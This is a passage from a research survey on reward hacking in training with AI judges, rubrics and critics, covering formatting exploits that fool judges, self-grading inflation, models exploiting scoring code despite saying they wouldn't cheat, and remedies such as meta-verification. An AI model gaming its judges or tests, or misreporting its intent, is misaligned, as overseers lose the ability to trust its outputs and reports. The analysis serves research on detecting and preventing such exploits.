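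The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored about as high as OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Policies built on the other two base models scored much lower on the benchmark. All these scores come from AI judges, so they can't show how much of the early, slower rise in gold score was real improvement.

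How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, said little about what would happen in training:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.90 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Stays low or falls |
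| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Keeps rising |

An audit on existing responses would have ranked the 14B judge with rubrics first. The most likely explanation for the last two rows is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its flaws, so an output that exploits them scores well with both. The other judges have different flaws, and the gold judge gives lower scores to policies that exploit them. If so, the rising gold score mainly shows how closely the small judge resembled the large one. The length of the reasoning also mattered, since judges that wrote 43 or 200 tokens on average produced policies with lower gold scores than one that wrote 982.

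### A jump from 5% to 95%

Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't fully protect it from being exploited. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that arose by accident in one of 16 training runs. In that run, Qwen3 4B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

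A model can't pick up obscure facts from training on unrelated questions, so Su checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% passed Su's check. Of the responses GPT-4o accepted, 85% failed the check. Matching words is a crude test, but for the original model it passed 8.0% of responses while the judge accepted 5.3%, so its crudeness can't account for the large gap after training. Su doesn't explain why the judge's 31.3% acceptance rate on this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

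The policy had learned a style, with headings, bullet points and sections of invented background, that GPT-4o tended to grade as correct. Repeating the grading wouldn't have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o gave 95% to 97% of the responses the same grade in all five runs. A rewriting test did reveal it. When GPT-4o was told to put the original model's answers into a similar layout without changing their content, the share it accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When a stronger model did the rewriting, the share rose to 20.0%. The stronger model may have written more persuasive layouts, or both models may have corrected a few answers. Because the test uses the original model's answers, a developer can run it before training starts.

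Su then replaced the judge's long list of grading instructions with a five-line prompt, removed random sampling, and didn't see the exploit again. The new prompt may have fixed the problem, but the exploit had been rare with the old one too. It appeared in only one of the 12 runs that used the old prompt; the other four of the 16 runs trained only on mathematics and didn't use that prompt. At that rate, it would take 35 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that anything had changed. Su reports "many more" configurations but doesn't say how many.

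### Models that grade themselves

Developers who have no reference answers sometimes let the model they are training judge its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3 4B answered each training question four times and judged its own answers. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. Zhou kept the reference answers out of both training and judging, and used them only for measurement.

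After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers on the test set, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the reward barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the key, the judge's pass rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's verdicts caused the damage, not the training method.

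The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. In the main experiment, Zhou held accuracy to about 20% by making the model answer without reasoning, so the gap could be at most about 80 points. It reached 73.5. When the model could reason step by step, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap was 8.6 points. Preventing the model from reasoning is artificial on school mathematics, but models are often wrong on hard tasks, where developers have the fewest reference answers and the most reason to use a judge.

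Other judges had the same weakness. Without any retraining, Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before the policy's training and 92% after it. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and the larger Qwen3 14B's rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used that rule as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed it rose from 41% to 73%.

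Whether a run goes wrong depends partly on chance. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation and two didn't, although the runs differed only in their random seed. A single run without inflation is therefore poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. Qwen3 4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject if unsure, but only 1.2% when told to commit to an answer first, with the policy's answer still in view. A judge that works independently and accepts only an exact match passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%. When a version that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer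 was used as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but it didn't make the policy more accurate.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these questions when allowed to reason, so its answers served as a fairly good answer key. On programming problems, committing to an answer first narrowed the gap for an 8B judge from 38 to 23 points but widened it for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

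A policy can also produce its own answer key by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each question many times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most frequent one. Suppose that on 60 of 100 mathematics questions, the most frequent answer is correct and the policy gives it 60% of the time. On the other 40, the most frequent answer is wrong and the policy gives the correct one 30% of the time. Accuracy starts at 48%. If training makes the policy always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 60%, even though the policy has learned no new mathematics.

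Despite that gain, accuracy on the 40 questions where the vote was wrong has fallen from 30% to zero, because the reward there had a negative J. Voting can't raise overall accuracy above 60% unless training on some questions also improves the answers to others. The collapse that Gupta and Joshi describe can then follow, since the reward depends only on agreement. A policy that answered every question with the same number would receive the full reward. The developer can't detect the problem from the rate of agreement, which rises whether the policy is settling on correct answers or wrong ones.

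### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

Rubrics are meant to make a judge harder to fool by replacing one overall impression with a list of specific criteria. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria a response meets divided by the total weight of the rubric. This can go wrong if the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To find misapplied criteria, they compared the training judge's decisions with those of a panel of stronger models. To find omissions, they had judges compare whole responses without a rubric.

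According to Gupta and Joshi, the weaker judge in that study had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8% on medical criteria, which gives a J of 0.83. Among the criteria that the policy newly gained credit for during training, the share credited by mistake grew from 39% to 65%, even though the judge's average error rates seem adequate. Those averages cover every criterion, including many that the policy already met or had no prospect of meeting. Training pushes the policy towards additional reward, which came increasingly from the judge's mistakes.

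A stronger judge showed no such trend, but the policy still got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure. In the results summarised in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge with the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

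The weights explain most of this. Criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a particular fact about pregnancy, carried 90.2% of the total weight. A policy can satisfy more of them by writing more, and it loses little if some of the extra material is wrong. Safety criteria had the same weakness, since a response could satisfy them by adding a standard warning to see a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that the judges without a rubric, which are also AI models, may share faults with the training judge. But a bias towards length can't explain those judges' verdicts, because they preferred the more concise responses.

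Missing criteria usually do less damage than criteria that reward the wrong behaviour. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while removing some of them lowered it only gradually.

Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric need different remedies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. They measure exploitation as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects. Leaving out criteria addresses the judge's mistakes, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training begins. The choice of judge also matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that training with different judges on the same rubric produced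 noticeably different policies.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks for exploits before and during the training of Beam, a model trained partly on office work such as reports and spreadsheets. Before training, the developers had AI agents try to earn credit without doing the work, then gave the resulting files to two judges. One judge applied the rubric, and the other decided whether the file achieved its professional purpose. A file that passed the rubric but failed its purpose pointed to a fault in the rubric or in how the judge applied it. During training, another judge looked for shortcuts and set the reward to zero when it found one. Because the model can also learn to get past that judge, the developers separately reviewed outputs for new exploits and withdrew the affected tasks until they had repaired them.

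It's hard to tell how well such a search works when nobody knows which exploits exist. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around this by giving the judge known biases and observing how the policy exploited them during training. They also built an auditing agent that looks for exploitation in the policy's outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the agent flagged all six of the hacked runs without having seen the judge. This is encouraging because the auditor won't know the judge's biases in ordinary training either. But results from six hacked runs don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag an honest run, and biases that researchers think to plant may be easier to spot than unexpected ones.

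### What else the training teaches

A model that learns to exploit its feedback may also behave worse in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 using the company's own coding environments. They trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat, then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. In a comparison run on the same tasks, they discouraged cheating. In the first run, once cheating succeeded in more than 2% of attempts, the model's scores for misaligned behaviour began to rise on all six evaluations. The experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is, because the documents made cheating easier to discover than it would normally be and the model was exploiting programs rather than AI judges.

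Models trained to cheat on tasks where the harm is minor can also cheat more on tasks where it is serious. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 models on examples of low-harm reward hacking, and their rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks where it required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour carry over. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

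A model could learn the formatting habit in Su's experiment without knowing anything about the judge. But some models work out how their output will be graded, then aim for a high grade instead of doing what the user asked. A model that does this could find faults in a judge it hasn't encountered before, including a second judge brought in to check the first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports early cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models exploited faults in METR's scoring code, even though they said when asked that they wouldn't cheat and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

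*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or changing a function that affects the score. In a comparison of two related models, the one with more reinforcement learning exploited the tasks in 13.9% of cases and the other in 0.6%. In 72% of the exploits, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate (Thaman, quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Reading the reasoning would therefore catch many exploits, but more than a quarter had no such rationale. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra also stresses the need for auditing methods that don't depend on a model's written reasoning.

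The newest models from some developers cheat much less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five benchmarks for AI agents and found that confirmed violations generally became more common with each release, then dropped sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These rates also depend on how many loopholes each benchmark has.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) published its own measurements and reported the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%, for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives results for individual models:

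| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The press release doesn't mention GPT-6.2 Astra, and its lowest figure is slightly below the lowest one here, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the results. The test has only 25 scenarios. Each must have been run several times to produce a rate of 0.8%, but repeating a scenario doesn't make the set more varied. Small differences between models could disappear with another 25 scenarios, but the gap between 4% and 60% is too large to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

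Telling a model not to cheat is only partly effective. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested five recent agents on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a readable copy of the solution. Instructing the agents not to exploit these opportunities reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cheated far more than the others. The agents also tended to cheat more on harder tasks, where an honest attempt is less likely to earn the reward.

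## Checking the reasons a critic gives

A critic is a trained model too, so it can exploit its reward. Suppose developers train a critic on proofs that experts have scored, and reward it for giving the same score as the expert. On a flawed proof, the critic can point to a fault that doesn't exist, give a low score and earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on the score. If 70% of the training proofs are flawed, a critic that invents a fault in every proof still earns 70% of the maximum.

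Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a critic on critiques whose reasoning they hadn't checked. They gave a small model a mathematics question, the correct solution and a policy's attempt, and asked for a step-by-step critique that ended in "True" or "False" and didn't mention the correct solution. They kept every critique that ended in the right word. When they later used reinforcement learning on data with more wrong attempts than correct ones, the critic drifted towards answering "False" every time, so they balanced the data.

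The finished critic was still useful for choosing among 16 answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by the critic's verdicts raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2% for a small policy and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a larger one. But voting uses only the verdicts, and a critique's reasons also have to be right if a person or policy is going to act on it.

### Critics that help people find faults

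In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to critique summaries by imitating human critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some of the people looking for faults in a summary also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

To test whether this helped with real faults, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The summary writers also judged whether each reader's critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from readers with help and 73% from readers without it, so readers with help weren't noticeably more likely to give invalid critiques. The writers rejected more than a quarter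 of the critiques from both groups.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's ratings of its critiques. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it invented bugs or complained about trivia. A reward model learned to predict their overall ratings, and the researchers used it to train CriticGPT.

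The inserted bug gave the contractors something definite to check. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about a critique when they had no known bug to compare it with.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than the reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT.

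Each extra comment is another chance to hit a real bug and another chance to invent one. The researchers controlled this balance by sampling 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length weight × number of comments

A larger weight selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would require collecting data and training a policy again for each setting.

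Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to those by unassisted people more than 60% of the time, according to OpenAI's own summary. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, but they missed some invented bugs, and the joint critiques still contained more invented bugs than critiques by people alone.

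The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the critique and checked the answer. In 24% of these cases, that person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters worked without critiques, they rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference between the two rates reflects which answers it flagged as well as any help the critiques gave. About three quarters of the warnings didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

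### DeepSeekMath-V2

People judged CriticGPT's critiques during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a model to judge the critiques for DeepSeekMath-V2, which was released in November 2025 and writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

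They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a random sample of the proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives a score on the same scale. At first its reward was

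critic's reward = format × (1 − |critic's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert scored a proof 0, a critic that gives it 0.5 earns half the reward, and a critic that gives it 0 earns the full reward regardless of which faults it names.

To close this gap, experts also scored a set of the critic's analyses. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. Its instructions are to judge only the faults that the analysis names. If none of them is real, the analysis scores 0. If some are real and others aren't, it scores 0.5. If all are real, it scores 1, or 0.5 when the wording is inaccurate or the critic's score doesn't follow from the faults. The critic then trained on a combined reward:

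critic's reward = format × score × meta

Here "score" is the agreement with the expert from the first formula, and "meta" is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms multiply, a critic that gives the correct score but supports it only with invented faults now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The critic also trained on the experts' ratings of analyses, so one model could serve as both critic and meta-verifier.

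On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's own scores stayed as accurate as before. But the critic had been trained to score well with that same meta-verifier. It may have become more truthful, or it may partly have learned what the meta-verifier scores highly, as policies do with AI judges. New expert ratings of the analyses would distinguish the two, but Shao and colleagues report only the meta-verifier's figure.

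The policy that writes the proofs trained on the critic's scores. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore included the self-assessment in the reward:

policy's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score match × meta)

The proof score comes from the critic. The score match is 1 minus the difference between the policy's score for its own proof and the critic's score, and "meta" rates the faults that the policy names. If the format is right and the meta rating is 1, the rewards are as follows:

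| Critic's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that can't solve a problem earns more by admitting it than by claiming its proof is correct, though a correct proof still earns far more. This incentive to be honest depends on the critic's accuracy. If the policy detects a fatal error that the critic has missed, it earns 1.00 for rating its proof perfect but only 0.76 for correctly rating it 0.

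### Labelling proofs without experts

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
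3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. The paper reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure.

Human experts graded the model's best proofs from three competitions. They judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where they also gave it partial credit on a fifth problem. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, it scored 118 out of 120. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

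DeepSeek's own critic graded the rest, including a comparison on 91 school-competition problems in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison is weak evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this line of critics and the other two models weren't. The measured gains from repeated self-correction on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad also depend on the critic's grades.

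The competition results are better evidence that the critic works. For each problem, the model kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 analyses or 16 rounds were up. Each problem that experts considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64. But the three competitions have only 24 problems in total. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a policy without the meta-verifier for comparison, so how much it contributed is unknown.

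### Why repeated checking needs a check on the reasons

A single analysis often misses a subtle flaw, so it makes sense to run the critic many times. The trouble is that every run is also an opportunity to invent a fault. Suppose that each analysis finds a real flaw in a flawed proof with probability 0.3, and invents one in a sound proof with probability 0.05. If the analyses are independent and a single report is enough to reject a proof, then with 16 analyses:

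flawed proofs caught = 1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7%

sound proofs wrongly flagged = 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Nearly every flawed proof is caught, but more than half of the sound ones are rejected too. Now suppose a meta-check keeps 90% of the real faults and 10% of the invented ones. Each analysis then yields a confirmed real fault with probability 0.27 and a confirmed invented one with probability 0.005:

flawed proofs caught = 1 − 0.73¹⁶ ≈ 99%

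sound proofs wrongly flagged = 1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 8%

Youden's J, which here is the first share minus the second, rises from 0.44 to 0.92.

A developer could also skip the meta-check and reject a proof only if several analyses report a flaw. How well this works depends on how hard the flaw is to find, so the table adds a subtler flaw that each analysis finds with probability 0.1.

| Reject the proof if | Ordinary flaws caught | Subtle flaws caught | Sound proofs wrongly flagged |
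|---|---|---|---|
| A single analysis reports a fault | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of 16 reports a fault | 99.7% | 81% | 56% |
| At least 3 of 16 report a fault | 90% | 21% | 4% |
| Any of 16 reports a fault that the meta-check confirms | 99% | 78% | 8% |

For ordinary flaws, counting reports works almost as well as the meta-check, with a J of 0.86. For subtle flaws, no threshold on the number of reports gives a J above 0.30, because a real fault that few analyses find has about as many reports as an invented one. The meta-check gives a J of 0.70 for these flaws because it examines the fault itself. Having three independent meta-checks vote on each reported fault reduces the share of sound proofs wrongly flagged from 8% to about 2%.

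These figures are a best case because real analyses aren't independent. If a critic can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, 16 analyses will miss it just as one does. If the critic tends to misjudge a sound step, many analyses will report the same nonexistent fault, and a meta-verifier built from the same model may well confirm it. An auditor can test for this with proofs whose flaws are known. In the example, all 16 analyses should miss an ordinary flaw only about 0.3% of the time. If the measured rate is much higher, running the critic more times won't fix the problem.

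### Image regions and revised critiques

Checking a written reason usually takes another language model, which can make mistakes. Some reasons can instead take a form that a program can check. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to decide whether an image matches its description. When a critic answers no, it draws a box around the part that is wrong. A program scores the box by dividing the area it shares with a reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, the score is one third.

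The researchers trained the same models to explain the fault in words instead, with another language model comparing each explanation with a reference explanation. On ViVerBench, a test of this kind of judgement, the two methods were practically equal:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained with boxes | Trained with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
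| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

On this evidence, the advantage of boxes over written reasons is speed, although the paper claims that boxes work better. Calculating the reward took 0.02 milliseconds per answer instead of 20, and each training step was about a fifth shorter. Boxes also remove the need for a judge, which written reasons could mislead, but the critic could still mark the right place for the wrong reason. The method needs a reference box for every faulty image, and some faults have no obvious location, such as when the description asks for a dog and the image has none.

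The same paper reports that rewarding the verdict and the location as separate tasks worked better than combining them in one reward. The combined reward gives credit for the location only when the verdict is right, so a critic that often gets the verdict wrong has few chances to learn to locate faults.

A critic can also review its own critique. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model judge each step of a mathematical solution, criticise its own judgements, and merge the two into a revised version. They compared this with majority votes over 16 independent judgements. They used each method to produce training data for two new critics, one that gave only its judgement of each step and one that also wrote out its reasons. They tested the critics on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there isn't one.

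| How the training labels were made | Critic without reasons | Critic with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One judgement, with access to the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then self-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Adding self-critique to a vote on the verdict showed little sign of helping, as it gained 0.3 points for one critic and lost 1.3 for the other. Voting on each step worked best. When the researchers labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels, they agreed with the step-by-step vote on 89% of steps and with a single judgement on 76%.

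Access to the correct answer helped less than voting did. Rahman and colleagues explain that this access led the model to approve flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and to reject sound steps when it was wrong. Methods like that of *Critique to Verify*, where the model writes its critique with the correct solution in view, may have the same problem, because a model that knows the verdict in advance can easily find reasons that fit it.

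The critic that wrote out its reasons scored lower on ProcessBench than the one that judged each step without reasons, but the policy it trained was more accurate, averaging 41.1% on three benchmarks compared with 34.0%. Nobody checked whether the reasons were true, so reasons can evidently be useful without meta-verification.

Rewarding individual steps also gave the policy something new to exploit. One version of the reward was 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct, plus 0.6 if the whole solution passed. A failed solution with two correct steps out of four earns 0.20. If the policy splits the easy parts into smaller steps, so that 18 out of 20 are correct, it earns 0.36 for the same failed solution. The policy learned to pad its solutions this way.

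### Critiques with a witness

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require every critique to include a witness, which is evidence of the fault that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness may be a counterexample to a claimed result, a test that the program fails, or two lines that contradict each other. If a critic says that a formula fails for n = 7, the checker can put 7 into the formula without following the rest of the proof.

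A valid witness proves that the answer is wrong, but its absence shows only that these critics didn't find a fault they could demonstrate in the time they had. Marro and colleagues describe a surviving answer as "critique-resilient" rather than correct, and a stronger critic may later prove it wrong.

They tested the idea on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote 44 questions and answered the other models' questions, which produced 2,464 answers for the models that wrote the questions to criticise. Other models then ruled on each disputed critique. When their rulings differed, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science judged the case. They could use any tool and spent about 90 hours in total.

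Some real faults have no short witness, such as a counterexample. A proof may leave out a necessary argument even though its result is true, so the critic has no counterexample to give. The rules therefore also allow a critic to point to a specific gap that makes the answer impossible to check in reasonable time. If the critic's claim stands, the answer counts as a failure.

### Is checking a fault easier than finding one?

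Meta-verification depends on the assumption that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. This is also a key assumption for Saunders and colleagues, who give some examples where it clearly holds. If a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a critic can point out that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and a checker needs to look at only a few digits. But the researchers chose these artificial tasks because critiques of them are easy to check, so the examples don't show how often the assumption holds for ordinary work.

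Marro and colleagues tested the quality of critiques more directly, treating GPT-5.4's judgements as correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with the models' critiques 88% to 96% of the time, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. A model that could solve few of the problems could therefore still criticise other models' answers fairly well. The gap probably exaggerates how much easier criticising is than solving, because a critique is much more likely to be right by luck than an answer to an open mathematics question. GPT-5.4 may also make some of the same mistakes as the models it graded.

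Each model, including the weakest, was also used in place of the human adjudicators. The resulting rankings of the eight models nearly matched those based on human rulings, with rank correlations of 0.98 or higher. This is encouraging, but a ranking averages over hundreds of rulings, so many individual mistakes that would matter in training could cancel out.

Checking a criticism seems to be easier when the fault is real, because the checker only has to follow the evidence. If the fault is invented, the checker may have to show that the disputed step is sound. For example, if a critic wrongly says that step 4 of a proof doesn't follow from step 3, the checker has to work out why it does, which can be as hard as writing that part of the proof. McAleese and colleagues give a similar reason for using inserted bugs, since contractors may struggle to check an obscure claim about unaltered code.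 Requiring a witness means the critic has to provide evidence, so the checker can dismiss an unsupported claim without proving the opposite.

Shao and colleagues say that meta-verification is easier than finding faults and that models learn it from fewer examples, but they publish no measurements of either. The assumption that it is easier is therefore well supported only for faults with a witness, and mostly plausible for complaints that an argument is unclear or incomplete.

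### Faults that nobody names

Meta-verification checks the faults a critique reports, so it can't detect faults the critique missed. Under DeepSeek's instructions, if an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier has to treat its fault-finding as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. While the critic trains on expert scores, the rest of the reward covers this case, because a critic that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives no reward.

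The automatic labelling procedure has no expert score to check its labels against. If all n analyses miss a flaw, the procedure labels the proof 1, and the next critic trains on it as an example of a sound proof. That critic can then learn to miss the same kind of flaw, however accurate the meta-verifier is.

Comparing answers can reveal some of these missed faults. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question where both answers had survived criticism. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), GPT-5.4 judged that the two answers couldn't both be right, so at least one contained an error that no critic had demonstrated. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the strongest models. The low figure for the strongest models doesn't rule out shared errors, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict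 each other.

A model may also detect that an answer is flawed without naming the flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to judge whether a summary had faults and to describe them. Choosing between summaries by the model's yes-or-no judgement gave better results than choosing by the faults it described, even when people checked those faults. The gap did not clearly shrink with larger models. An answer that the critic rates poorly without giving a valid reason is therefore worth sending to an expert.

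As with AI judges, an auditor can estimate how many faults a critic misses by inserting known ones, but the estimate may not hold for the mistakes a policy makes itself. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the errors that raters had caught in ChatGPT's code.

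## Panels of judges and debate

One judge may miss a fault that another would catch, so developers often use more than one model. Several judges can vote on an output, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Alternatively, a second model can argue against the output before a single judge decides, but the judge must be able to tell a sound objection from an unsound one for this to help.

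### Independent and shared errors

Take the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, for a Youden's J of 0.70. Suppose three judges have these error rates and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority accepts a wrong answer only if at least two of them err on it:

false-positive rate = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

The same calculation gives a false-negative rate of about 3%, so J rises to 0.87. With nine such judges, J reaches 0.98. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the vote always matches any single judge's decision, and J stays at 0.70.

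Real panels fall somewhere in between. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

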